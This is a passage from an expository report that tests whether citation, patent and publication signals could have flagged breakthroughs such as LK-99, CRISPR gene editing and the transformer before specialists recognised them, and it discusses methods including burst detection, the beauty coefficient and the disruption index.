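The estimate for cold fusion also uses data up to 2005, sixteen years after the Utah announcement, and nobody has shown what the network looked like in 1990. Fields reach the transition at very different sizes. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) puts it at 18 authors for bird flu, 171 for quantum computing, 915 for string theory and 6,285 for sustainability science. Cold fusion had 1,637 authors in all, so its size alone doesn't rule out a late transition.

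A larger study, *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (Citron and Way, 2018), weakens the test further. It used software to sort 189,000 condensed matter physics papers from arXiv into 50 topics by their wording. Authors formed a dense giant component in 22 topics and showed little or no sign of one in nine. Ten experimental topics that lacked a large component on arXiv had one in the more complete Web of Science database, so missing papers explain some of the failures.

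The result also depends on how long each collaboration is counted. When Citron and Way deleted links that researchers hadn't renewed within two or five years, the giant component grew much more slowly in some topics and never formed in others. They warn that a topic without a dense component may still be well established. A detector that treated a missing component as a sign of bad science would wrongly reject many ordinary fields.

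Bettencourt and Kaiser call the transition a necessary but probably not sufficient condition for a breakthrough, because very large collections that aren't single fields, such as all US patents, also go through it. They also call it "probably impossible" to find a field's very first papers without knowing what came later.

### LK-99

On 22 July 2023, a team led by Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim of the Quantum Energy Research Centre, a small company in Seoul, posted two preprints about LK-99, a compound of copper, lead, phosphorus and oxygen. They claimed that it was a superconductor at normal pressure and at temperatures up to at least 127 °C. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and all confirmed ones need extreme cold or extreme pressure. One that worked at room temperature and normal pressure could greatly improve power grids and magnets.

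The evidence was a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet and a sudden tenfold drop in electrical resistivity at 104.8 °C. In *How science sleuths showed LK-99 isn’t a superconductor* (2023), Garisto follows the dozens of replication attempts for the journal *Nature*. The claim lasted about three weeks:

- **7 August:** A team at Peking University reported that its own samples half-floated because of ordinary magnetism, like iron filings.
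- **8 August:** A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that the drop in resistivity came from copper sulfide, an impurity left by the recipe. A sample that was 70% copper sulfide showed a sharp drop, and one with 5% didn't.
- **14 August:** A team at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart reported that it had grown pure crystals, which were transparent, purple and insulating.

The chemist Prashant Jain provided the key clue when he recognized 104 °C as the temperature at which copper sulfide changes its structure and below which its resistivity drops. Later that year, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues, 2023) reproduced all the anomalies that the Seoul team had presented as evidence and traced them to the copper sulfide impurity.

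A citation method that runs once a year would have been no use here. The map for the end of 2022 would predate the surge, and the next one, at the end of 2023, would come more than four months after the pure crystals. Its result would depend on how the algorithm grouped the papers. If the LK-99 papers formed their own cluster, a few dozen papers would be enough to meet the minimum of 20 that Klavans and colleagues set, and a topic made up only of new papers would score very high. The method would then flag a material that specialists had already rejected. If the papers joined a large existing cluster on superconductivity, they would barely change its score. A database that covers only journals would miss most of the surge anyway, because the early replications were preprints.

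A patent application on LK-99 appeared in March 2023, and a Korean journal accepted a paper on it in April, but hardly anyone read them until the preprints came out in July. A method that relies on other scientists' reactions therefore had nothing to detect before then.

Cold fusion lasted long enough to cause a false alarm in a method that uses yearly data, but LK-99 didn't. One likely reason is that chemists could make LK-99 from a published recipe within days and post their results immediately. In 1989, arXiv didn't exist. Cold fusion papers peaked in 1990, even though most specialists had become sceptical by then.

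Faster data would probably have led to a false alarm on LK-99, because a system that tracked downloads or new preprints every day would have flagged the claim before the end of July, while it was still unresolved. People's quick judgments were no safer a guide. Many superconductivity specialists doubted the claim from the start, but in early August the probability of a successful replication on a prediction market briefly stood at 60%.

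## CRISPR gene editing

CRISPR gene editing is a cheap way to change DNA at a chosen place. Scientists have documented each step towards it, so researchers can compare the signals in the literature with what specialists were doing at the time.

CRISPR began as an immune system in bacteria and archaea, which are single-celled microbes. When a virus attacks, the microbe can store a short piece of the virus's DNA, called a spacer, between copies of a repeated sequence in its own genome. The microbe copies its spacers into RNA, and if the same virus returns, the RNA guides a protein such as Cas9 to the matching DNA. Cas9 then cuts both strands. To edit a gene, researchers give Cas9 an RNA that matches the site they want to cut. The cell repairs the cut either imperfectly, which often disables the gene, or by copying in a new sequence that the researchers supply. Aiming Cas9 at a new site takes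 only a new piece of RNA, whereas TALENs, an earlier editing tool, need a new protein for each site.

### From odd repeats to a Nobel Prize

Lander's *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016) supplies most of the dates in this table.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1987 | A Japanese group reports an odd repeated sequence in the bacterium *E. coli* |
| 1993 | Francisco Mojica, a graduate student in Alicante, reports similar repeats in a salt-loving archaeon |
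| 2000 | Mojica has found the repeats in 20 microbes |
| 2005 | Three groups report that spacers match the DNA of viruses and other invaders |
| 2007 | Scientists at Danisco, a maker of dairy cultures, and their partners prove that bacteria gain immunity this way |
| 2008 | Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer show that CRISPR targets DNA, and predict its use outside microbes |
| June 2012 | Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna publish a method for programming Cas9 to cut chosen DNA in a test tube |
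| January 2013 | Groups led by Feng Zhang and George Church report editing human cells |
| 2020 | Charpentier and Doudna win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry |

Lander's article caused a dispute. Vence reports in *“Heroes of CRISPR” Disputed* that Lander ran the Broad Institute, which was fighting over CRISPR patents, and that the article didn't disclose this. The conflict of interest matters most for judging who deserves credit for the final steps. Mojica's own account of the early years agrees with Lander's on the main events.

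Specialists took up CRISPR in two waves, starting with microbiologists. *The discovery of CRISPR in archaea and bacteria* (Mojica and Rodriguez-Valera, 2016) describes years in which the repeats attracted very little attention, then a "golden age" after the three papers of 2005. Danisco's team began its experiments that year. John van der Oost, a Dutch biochemist, heard about CRISPR in 2005 and diverted part of a grant to it.

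Gene-editing researchers turned to CRISPR about six years later. In February 2011, Zhang heard a talk on CRISPR and then read the entire literature on it. By April he had achieved a modest effect with it in human cells. By late summer 2012, several other groups were racing to get CRISPR working in human cells.

### What the papers showed

The first sharp rise in CRISPR papers came in 2008, according to *CRISPR Technology*, which searched a large collection of papers and patents for work related to medicine. In *Mining-Guided Machine Learning Analyses Revealed the Latest Trends in Neuro-Oncology*, Hana, Tanaka and colleagues (2019) used a method called MINERVA, which multiplies the number of papers on a topic in each journal by the journal's impact factor, adds up the results, and projects the yearly growth of the total. When they ran it on past CRISPR data, all three of their models also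 predicted a marked increase in 2008. They concluded that a forecaster could have anticipated an important discovery four years before it happened.

That conclusion is too strong. The team searched for "CRISPR", "Cas 9" and "RNA-guided", words that nobody would have combined in 2008 without knowing what came later. Lander points out that early papers called the *cas9* gene *cas5* or *csn1*. The method also replaces a total of zero with 1.081, so a topic that goes from no papers to one paper in *Nature*, which has an impact factor of about 40, appears to grow 37-fold. Its 15 journals include neither of the two that published the 2005 papers. The team also didn't check how many other sets of three keywords would have produced a similar jump without a breakthrough following. In brain tumour research, the field MINERVA was built for, 38% of the topics it predicted would be in the top 20 were,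 compared with 25% by chance.

2008 is a plausible date for a first signal, since it follows the proof of bacterial immunity by a year, but that signal concerned microbiology. Gene editing shows up in the counts only in 2013. In *Determination of factors driving the genome editing field in the CRISPR era*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe CRISPR as a "niche" subject until that year, when it overtook all the older editing tools within months of the first papers on human cells. Their software, which sorts each year's papers into topics, found 9 topics before 2013 and 64 between 2013 and 2018. The topic "guide RNA" first appeared in 2013. One of the team, Rodolphe Barrangou, was the first author of the 2007 proof and has an interest in the field's importance, but other counts give a similar date. In *CRISPR in Nucleic Acids Research*, Stoddard and Fox (2016) report four PubMed papers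 on "CRISPR + Cas9" from 2012 and project more than 2,000 for 2016, though part of that jump comes from the change of the gene's name to Cas9.

Burst detection, a standard technique, treats a stream of papers as switching between a normal and a faster rate, and flags the switch. Gracia notes that such methods describe a burst while it is happening. A burst detector run once a year would probably have flagged bacterial CRISPR in early 2009, from 2008 data, and CRISPR gene editing in early 2014, from 2013 data. The NIH team's test periods include neither 2008 nor 2013.

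An alert in 2009 could have been valuable. Marraffini and Sontheimer had just written that programmable cutting of DNA could be very useful if the system worked outside microbes. An official who followed the alert and read the leading papers would have found the idea of gene editing more than three years before the test-tube experiments of 2012. But CRISPR would have been one entry on a list of perhaps 1,500, roughly the number of clusters that Klavans and colleagues flagged.

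A funder looking for better gene editing would probably have missed CRISPR, because the CRISPR papers were among studies of microbes, while the editing literature was about zinc-finger nucleases and TALENs. In late 2009, two groups worked out how TALEs, the proteins behind TALENs, recognise DNA, and by 2011 researchers had adapted them to mammalian cells. A growth method applied to gene editing in 2011 might well have pointed to TALENs. According to Huang and colleagues, the number of papers on the older tools has declined since CRISPR editing arrived.

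### What the patents showed

Patents came later than the papers. Marraffini and Sontheimer applied in 2008 for a patent that covered editing the genomes of higher organisms, but they lacked supporting experiments and eventually abandoned the application. Virginijus Šikšnys, a Lithuanian biochemist whose group was also programming Cas9, filed in March 2012. Patent applications are usually published after 18 months, so his would have become public around September 2013, eight months after the papers on human cells. Charpentier and Doudna's group and Zhang's group also filed during 2012, according to *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system*.

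Counts of granted patents rose even later. Magee, Kleyn and colleagues (2018), in *Pre-existing technological core and roots for the CRISPR breakthrough*, found that the US patent office granted a steady 40 to 60 genome engineering patents a year from 1999 to 2012. The number reached 115 to 120 only in 2016 and 2017. Applications rose sooner, and *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents* cites a count of hundreds worldwide through 2014. The US patent office created a class for CRISPR patents in 2017, when thousands of laboratories were already using the technique.

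Magee and colleagues also applied the MIT method that uses the centrality of a technology's patents to estimate how fast it improves. They estimated rates of about 4% a year for genome engineering and 9% for the patents on which CRISPR patents build, both below average. At 9%, performance doubles in just under eight years. The method assumes smooth exponential progress, so it is badly suited to a field in which a new tool from microbiology suddenly replaces the old ones. Magee and colleagues instead interpret the low rates as a sign that CRISPR may keep improving for a long time.

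### Lists that people made at the time

Lists of emerging topics published before the outcome was known are a fairer test. *Identifying emerging topics in science and technology* (Small, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) provides such a list for the relevant years. It combines two maps of the literature, one built from direct citations and the other from co-citations, on the principle that agreement between two models is better evidence than either alone.

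Their 2013 presentation, *Validating emerging topics in science and technology*, describes maps of 18 million Scopus papers from 1996 to 2010. Most direct-citation clusters lasted all 15 years, so a new one suggested an emerging topic. Co-citation clusters were short-lived, and the team linked them from year to year into threads. A direct-citation cluster scored well if many of its papers belonged to threads that were in their first year. One cluster with 58 of its 64 papers in new threads scored 55. The team selected the 25 highest-scoring clusters for each year from 2007 to 2010, which gave 71 distinct topics because some appeared in more than one year.

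CRISPR isn't among the 20 topics that the presentation describes in detail, or among those it credits with awards. It was probably missing from the remaining topics too, because the score favours topics with many new papers and CRISPR was still a small field. The 20 include iron-based superconductors, swine flu, cloud computing and the safety of a fragrance ingredient. The fragrance topic qualified because a single journal issue covered it.

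The list couldn't have included CRISPR gene editing because the technique didn't exist yet. Topics entered the list on average 2.3 years after their key paper or triggering event, and the same lag after June 2012 would have put gene editing on a list for 2014. The fastest cases, such as iron-based superconductors, had no lag.

Small and colleagues had not looked for missed topics when they drew up their list, so they checked whether prize-winners' work fell in emerging clusters. Four of 51 Lasker winners had work in a top-25 cluster, compared with 5 of 11 winners of the newer Breakthrough Prize in life sciences, which tends to honour more recent work. They concluded that the check was neither conclusive nor statistically significant.

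The data company Thomson Reuters published lists of "research fronts", groups of highly cited papers linked by co-citation. Times Higher Education's *Hot research fronts in 2008* (2009) and its later *Top research fronts for 2008* each name ten, and CRISPR is on neither. Every front on the later list had more than 1,100 citations, so a niche subject was unlikely to appear. The closest entry, on small RNAs that silence genes, concerned a different mechanism. The JRC's weak-signal editions described earlier date from 2019 onwards, too late to give early warning of CRISPR.

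Citation data identified CRISPR's leading scientists before the Nobel committee did. On 24 September 2015, Thomson Reuters named Charpentier and Doudna among its Citation Laureates, the scientists it forecasts will win Nobel Prizes. The company chooses people who rank in the top 1% by citations in their research areas, according to Scientific American's *Nobel Prize Predictions See Honors for Gene Editing Technology*. Thomson Reuters said it had correctly forecast 37 winners since 2002. But the forecasts have no deadline, so none can be proved wrong while the scientist is alive, and the number of winners is hard to interpret without the total number of people named.

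The table compares three signals with the dates on which specialists moved in, taken as 2005 for microbiology and 2011 for gene editing.

| Signal | Compared with specialists | Compared with programmable cutting (2012) | Compared with the Nobel (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in CRISPR papers, 2008 | 3 years after | 4 years before | 12 years before |
| CRISPR overtakes older editing tools, 2013 | 2 years after | 1 year after | 7 years before |
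| Citation Laureates, 2015 | 4 years after | 3 years after | 5 years before |

### Sleeping beauties

The early CRISPR papers raise the question of what citation methods miss. Some papers go almost uncited for years before other scientists take them up. Van Raan, one of the Leiden team behind the "breakout" rules, called them "sleeping beauties". According to *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets*, his criteria limit a sleeping paper to an average of two citations a year. He then measures how long the sleep lasts and how many citations a year the paper receives in the four years after it wakes.

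Any such thresholds are arbitrary. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced them with a score that they call the beauty coefficient. Draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. Then:

B = sum, over the years up to the peak, of (line − actual citations) / (actual citations, or 1 if there were none)

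Suppose a paper has no citations until its tenth year, when it gets 50. The line from publication to that peak rises by 5 a year, so the gaps are 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 45, and B is 225. A paper whose citations climbed steadily to the same peak would have a B of 0.

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers and found a continuous range, with no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. They conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional. One paper, published by the statistician Karl Pearson in 1901, was rarely cited for more than a century. Glänzel and Garfield think delayed recognition is rare. Of 450,000 papers from 1980, they found about 58 (1.3 per 10,000) that were rarely cited for five years and then highly cited over the next fifteen. The findings are compatible because Glänzel and Garfield counted only extreme cases, while Ke and colleagues measured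 degrees of delay.

Neither approach helps with early detection. In the example, the paper's B would have been 0 the year before it woke, the same as for a paper that is never cited. Most sleeping papers also never wake. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance of waking at about one in a thousand for papers with few or no citations in their first five years.

The 1987 paper is the best candidate for a sleeping beauty in CRISPR's history. Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre (2018), in *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence*, trace the first hint of CRISPR to it, and Lander writes that it made little of the repeats. No one published a convincing account of what the repeats were for until 18 years later. The subject still got some attention in the 1990s, when researchers used similar repeats to tell strains of tuberculosis bacteria apart. CRISPR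 also fits another of Ke and colleagues' findings, that the most extreme sleeping beauties often become important outside their original field.

The 2005 CRISPR papers don't fit the pattern of delayed recognition after publication. Other groups took them up within months, and a Wikipedia article on CRISPR appeared on 30 June 2005, five months after Mojica's paper, according to *A diachronic perspective on citation latency in Wikipedia articles on CRISPR/Cas-9*. Their longer delay came before publication.

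### What the journals turned down

Lander worked partly from journals' rejection letters, and his account gives these cases.

| Work | Rejected by | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Mojica: spacers match viruses | *Nature*, *PNAS*, *Molecular Microbiology*, *Nucleic Acids Research* | February 2005 |
| Gilles Vergnaud: same link, in plague bacteria | *PNAS*, *Journal of Bacteriology*, *Nucleic Acids Research*, *Genome Research* | March 2005 |
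| Alexander Bolotin: same link | One other journal | September 2005 |
| Šikšnys: programmable cutting by Cas9 | *Cell* | September 2012 |

Accounts differ on why journals rejected Mojica's paper. Lander reports that an editor at *Nature* claimed the key idea was already known, and that *PNAS* (the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) rejected it for too little "novelty and importance". Mojica and Rodriguez-Valera blame the lack of solid experimental evidence. That objection was reasonable, because Mojica's team had tried to confirm the idea in *E. coli* and got highly variable results. Other researchers later explained these results by showing that a protein usually keeps the CRISPR system switched off in common laboratory strains. Experiments in a dairy bacterium eventually proved the idea.

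The editors could not have found evidence of their mistake in the public record of 2003. An unpublished manuscript has no citations, and the existing papers had used several names for the repeats, including TREPs, SRSRs and SPIDRs, before two groups agreed on "CRISPR". A chart of that term's use would therefore have started near zero in 2002.

The journals had better evidence, because two groups had independently reached the same conclusion from different microbes. *PNAS* and *Nucleic Acids Research* rejected both papers. Mojica and Rodriguez-Valera think the appearance of three independent reports eventually overcame the general reluctance. If the groups had posted preprints, anyone could have seen that their conclusions matched, but a method that needs dozens of papers would not have detected the match from two.

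Šikšnys's case is different because a signal did exist. When he submitted his paper to *Cell* on 6 April 2012, the number of CRISPR papers had been increasing for four years. The journal rejected it six days later without review, and its editor has since agreed that the paper was very important. A chart of the field's growth might have persuaded the editor to ask for reviews, but it couldn't have shown that this manuscript mattered more than others on CRISPR. The delay put Šikšnys behind Charpentier and Doudna, who submitted their paper to *Science* on 8 June. Theirs appeared online 20 days later, and his appeared in *PNAS* on 4 September, 68 days after theirs.

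Even then, experts doubted that CRISPR would work well in human cells. Lander cites two sceptical articles from September 2012, one by Barrangou. The doubts were reasonable because human cells keep their much larger genomes packed inside a nucleus, and attempts to transfer other simple microbial systems had failed. Citation data couldn't have answered the question, which depended on an experiment. Zhang's group already had reliable edits in human cells by the middle of 2012, but it didn't submit its paper until 5 October.

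## The transformer

CRISPR papers had been increasing for four years before anyone used the system to edit human genes. There was no comparable warning period for the transformer, because researchers were copying it within months of its first appearance.

Nearly all large language models use a neural network design called the transformer. Until 2017, the standard design for language was the recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. By the end of a long sentence, the summary has lost much of the beginning. Training is also slow, because the computer can't process a word until it has finished the one before.

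In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism called attention to a recurrent translation system. For each word of the translation, the system assigns a weight to every word of the original sentence and draws mostly on those with the highest weights. The transformer discards the recurrent network and keeps the attention. It gives each word three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a word, it multiplies the word's query by the key of every word in the sentence, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

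score of word j = (query · key of word j) / √d

Here d is the length of the key, which was 64 in the original model. The network raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which produces weights that add up to 1. With two words and scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 88% and 12%. The word's new representation is the weighted average of all the values. A computer can do this for every word at once, so training is much faster.

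In *Attention is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) reported a BLEU score of 28.4 for English-to-German translation, about two points above the previous best. BLEU measures how closely a machine's output matches human translations.

### How quickly people noticed

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio add attention to a recurrent translation system |
| 2016 | Google Translate adopts a recurrent network with attention |
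| 12 June 2017 | A Google team posts the transformer preprint |
| December 2017 | The team presents it at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference |
| June 2018 | OpenAI releases GPT, a transformer that generates text |
| October 2018 | Google releases BERT, a transformer that analyses text |
| October 2019 | Google begins using BERT to process searches |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

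In 2016, before any paper had shown it, Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's eight inventors at Google, suspected that attention might be enough for translation without recurrence. Most specialists would have disagreed, including his father, a well-known computational linguist. Uszkoreit had already co-written a paper that year that used attention without recurrence to compare pairs of sentences, so a reader could have found the technique but no evidence that it worked for translation.

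Specialists changed their minds quickly. The reviews that NIPS (2017) published with the paper were written in the months between the preprint and the conference. One reviewer called the work "already the talk of the community" and reported that many people were trying to replicate it. This reviewer, who had spent a lot of time reimplementing the model, predicted an almost instant impact on language research but found none of the individual techniques strikingly novel. The other two reviewers were positive but less excited, and one wanted a formal definition of the attention mechanism and significance tests. The conference programme lists *Attention is All you Need* as a poster.

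Reactions outside the field were mixed. According to Air Street Press' *who remembers capsule networks*, an investment firm's commentary, most people in the first discussion of the paper on the technology forum Hacker News were interested or admiring, but some expected it to be out of date within months. Semiconductor Engineering's *Is The Transformer Era Over?* reports that machine-learning researchers adopted the transformer quickly but that the public discussed it little until ChatGPT. In March 2024, almost seven years after the paper appeared, about 2,200 people came to hear a panel about it and another 10,000 watched online, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googler Who Sparked AI Boom Fears Progress Is Plateauing* (2025).

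### Whom an alert could have beaten

The paper now has more than 150,000 citations, but this total doesn't show how many came in its first two years, and no study appears to have published a clean yearly count. The share of papers using each design is a useful substitute. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues sorted 23,567 preprints on language modelling from 2013 to 2022 by design. Recurrent networks peaked at 43% in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while transformers rose from zero to 47%.

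The table below applies three methods from earlier sections to these dates. It assumes each method had complete data and would have flagged the paper, so it shows the best case.

| Signal | Date | Compared with BERT | Compared with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster growth score, using 2018 data | Early 2019 | About 3 months after | Almost 4 years before |
| Leiden inflow rule, at the end of its window | June 2020 | 20 months after | 29 months before |
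| Five-year disruption index | June 2022 | 44 months after | 5 months before |

None of these signals could have revealed the transformer's importance before specialists recognized it. A funder or a government without its own AI researchers could have used them to recognize it up to four years before the general public did, but the most important companies had already acted.

Even the early alert might not have pointed to the transformer. The growth forecasts of Klavans and colleagues place new papers in existing clusters, so the first transformer papers would probably have joined a cluster on neural machine translation, which was already growing quickly because of recurrent networks. An analyst alerted to that cluster could have funded more work on recurrent networks just before transformers replaced them.

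No forecast based on pre-2019 publication data appears to have singled out attention models. The closest is a list that Klavans and colleagues published in 2020, based on 2018 data. It included image captioning, a task for which researchers already used attention.

Signals for the whole field changed, but not in a way that would have pointed to the transformer. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) measured the share of language researchers' citations that went to papers at least ten years old. This share peaked at about 30% in 2014 and fell to about 17.5% by 2021. The study attributes most of the drop to the growing number of papers and the shift to deep learning and transformers. But the fall began three years before the transformer appeared, so an observer could have inferred from it only that something in the field was changing.

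*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) found a break in 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. It measured how unevenly computer scientists' attention was distributed, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everything has an equal share and close to 1 when a few items take almost everything. The coefficient had been flat for decades, but from 2017 it rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. That is less than 0.01 a year on average, so nobody could have distinguished the first year or two from noise.

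### An alarm based on abstracts

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues looked for a signal that doesn't need citations. They used a language model to record from each abstract whether the paper relied on recurrent networks, disputed them or pointed out their limitations. Their method raises an alarm when the quarterly share of papers in one of these categories rises more than two standard deviations above its early average and stays there for two quarters.

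The alarm went off in the first quarter of 2016, five quarters before the transformer preprint. The team counts only these five quarters of the alarm's 25-quarter lead over the disruption index as truly anticipating the breakthrough.

That is doubtful. The alarm went off because the share of papers relying on recurrent networks had climbed from an average of about 20% to 62%, so it marked the old design's greatest popularity. In early 2016, an analyst would naturally have concluded that recurrent networks had won. Disputes and complaints, the two measures that could have revealed dissatisfaction, moved in the expected direction but never crossed the threshold.

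The team fixed its rules in advance, and the alarm stayed silent on a comparison set of language papers that the change didn't affect. It went off between early 2015 and early 2016 under 74% of the 108 alternative settings, and never under the rest. But the team chose the transformer because it was already famous. In a second case, the switch to deep neural networks in image recognition, the earliest alarm came one quarter after the breakthrough paper.

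A simple count of papers mentioning "attention", "self-attention" or "transformer" never triggered the alarm, even though transformers later accounted for almost half of the field. The alarm rule may be at fault, since it works better for sudden jumps than for gradual growth. A more basic problem is that nobody could have chosen "transformer" as a search term before June 2017. Even afterwards, the word appeared in only about a quarter of the abstracts of papers that had moved away from recurrence.

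### Why computing is hard to track

Computer scientists publish mainly through preprints and conferences, and the databases handle both badly. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues could not score the transformer paper in OpenAlex, for example, because its citations are split among several records. A monitoring system that relied on this data could have missed one of the most-cited papers of the century.

*Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) found similar gaps in OpenAlex, which often lacked the names of computing conferences and journals or confused them with one another. To correct this, the study matched 3.7 million papers with DBLP, a computer science bibliography. *CiteRadar* (2026) warns that OpenAlex may omit technical reports, small workshops and some preprints, and that in the worst cases about a quarter of citing papers can't be matched to an author record. These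 gaps matter for methods that count new citing authors, such as the Leiden inflow rule. DELPHI would have missed the transformer because it covered 42 journals and no conferences.

Searching for the transformer by name is unreliable because the word also refers to electrical equipment. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) compared OpenAlex citation trends with the known history of language models. The trend for "Transformer" had no relation to the technology's timeline, even when the search excluded everything before 2017. The trend for "Attention" tended to move in the opposite direction.

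Software leaves even less evidence. Vaswani and colleagues built their model in a public code library, and the NIPS reviewer who reimplemented it worked partly from the code. An engineer can use such a library to build a product without ever writing a paper. When Google added BERT to its search engine, the change reached a huge number of users but required no citations.

Researchers who do write papers also stop citing well-known tools. *Detecting and analyzing missing citations to published scientific entities* (2022) found 475 methods and other named items in computer science and mathematics that papers used without citing the source. One is Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. This mostly affects established tools, so it distorts measures of lasting influence more than it delays an early alert.

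### The disruption index

The disruption index aims to distinguish work that replaces its predecessors from work that builds on them. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, in *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* (2026), explain the calculation, which sorts later papers into three groups:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

- F is the number of papers that cite the work but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite the work and at least one of its references.
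- R is the number that cite its references but not the work itself.

The index runs from −1 to 1. If 60 later papers cite only the new work, 20 cite it along with its references, and 120 cite only the references, then D = (60 − 20) / 200 = 0.20.

If the reference list had also included a famous paper that 3,800 other papers cite, D would fall to 40 / 4,000 = 0.01, although the discovery and its influence would be the same. Leibel and colleagues point out that this rewards authors for leaving out important sources. The transformer paper cites several very popular works, including the one that introduced the long short-term memory (LSTM), the most widely used recurrent network.

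Li, Lin and Wu (2025) report in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* that the 1953 paper on the double helix scores 0.96, in the top 1%, while the 2001 draft of the human genome scores −0.005, in the bottom 13%. They consider this result fair because the genome paper extended existing knowledge on a large scale without overturning it. If the human genome counts as a breakthrough, though, its low score is a miss.

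Ustyuzhanin and colleagues calculated the index for language research in three ways, and all three versions stayed near zero while transformers were taking over. The 2014 attention paper scored +0.10 and BERT −0.06. A likely reason is that researchers keep citing the work that a new method replaces. *The backbone of science* (2026) analysed a citation network in which the transformer paper has the most links, 1,173, but a 2014 paper on translation with recurrent networks has almost as many, 1,102.

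#### What the critics object to

In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defend the index but narrow its meaning. They conclude that it measures whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles, rather than how innovative the paper is in absolute terms. This makes the index hard to apply to the transformer paper. It cites the LSTM, which transformers replaced for most language tasks, but also general tools such as dropout, a training technique that transformers use too. If a paper's most-cited reference is a tool that remains in use, the index can't show what the paper did replace.

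Li and colleagues found that new methods also take longer to displace old ones than new theories do. The transformer is a method, so five years may not be enough.

Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, object to what the index counts as disruption. They checked whether each citing paper also cited the surrounding literature. About 74% of the "disruptive" citations were isolated, meaning that the citing paper mentioned neither the work's references nor other papers that cite it. Such citations usually mean that someone has borrowed a tool. For example, the transformer paper briefly cites layer normalization, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a network stable, without discussing the research around it. Likewise, if a biologist uses a transformer and cites the transformer paper without the related literature, the citation will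 raise that paper's disruption score, although the transformer has not displaced any earlier idea in biology.

Fang and Evans propose separating these uses. Their "foundation" measure counts citations from papers that also discuss many of the studies that built on the work. It identified Nobel-winning papers better than the disruption index, but it depends even more on later papers, because those follow-up studies have to exist first.

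Leibel and colleagues compared disruption scores with researchers' own judgements of their papers. Researchers who considered their work groundbreaking didn't tend to have higher scores, though this is not decisive because scientists may be poor judges of their own work. The study also cites an analysis of 335 papers that *Science* magazine had featured in its breakthroughs of the year. Only 11% of them challenged the existing literature, so an index that measures such challenges may miss most breakthroughs.

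Another problem arises when two teams make the same discovery. In November 1974, two groups announced the same new particle in the same journal issue and cited each other. Each later paper that cited both then counted as evidence that the two papers built on old work. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption*, reports that this dropped them from the top 4% to the bottom 1%. A new measure maps the entire citation network and compares the work each paper drew on with the work it inspired. It put both papers in the top 7%. But it can't score papers with very few citations, which rules out most new ones, and tracking changes over time requires compute-intensive retraining. A similar measure built by Ustyuzhanin and colleagues didn't rise during the shift to transformers either.

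All of these measures detect breakthroughs late because they describe what other scientists did after a discovery. A language model can avoid this delay by rating a paper's potential from its title and abstract on the day it appears. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) includes such ratings, from 0 to 10, for 36,113 papers from the ICLR conference. However, the model's ratings of old papers may just reflect training data about which ones became famous.

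### Capsule networks, the rival that faded

The same NIPS conference accepted another paper proposing a new design, which attracted much early interest. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) proposed grouping artificial neurons into "capsules" for recognising images. Each capsule outputs a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's length represents the probability that an object is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and size. Capsules in one layer predict the output of capsules in the next, and the network strengthens the connections whose predictions agree.

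The press covered capsule networks far sooner than transformers. The capsule preprint appeared in October 2017, and by 6 November the trade site ETCentric had covered it in Kaufman (2017), *Google's Geoff Hinton Tests Capsule Networks as AI Solution*. A week later, *Dynamic routing between capsules* (2017), a post on the computing research blog The Morning Paper, described "big excitement" about the idea. Geoffrey Hinton's reputation probably helped, since he had been central to the rise of neural networks.

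Researchers took up the idea and published new ways of routing signals between capsules every year from 2018 to 2021, so a method based on growth or new authors could well have flagged the topic. But according to Air Street Press, capsules needed more computation than standard image networks, were harder to train and gave no clear advantage on real tasks. In 2021, *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network* reported that some widely believed benefits of capsules could be wrong, partly because earlier studies had compared them with a weak version of the standard network.

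No study appears to have compared the early citations of the transformer and capsule papers, so it isn't clear how similar they looked in 2018 or 2019. *Most Influential NEURIPS 2017 Paper* (2026), a ranking from the commercial site Paper Digest, places the capsule paper 14th among the hundreds from that year's conference. A detector that flagged it in 2018 would be counted as correct in any test that defines a breakthrough as a paper in the top 5% by citations.

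The conference reviews separate the two designs better. One NIPS reviewer of the capsule paper thought the idea "could really take off". The other two noticed that its good results came from images of handwritten digits, a test on which existing methods were already nearly perfect. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, its error rate was 15.7%, similar to early results from standard networks. The transformer beat the best existing systems on a standard translation test and needed less computation to train. This difference in results was visible in December 2017, before either paper had many citations.

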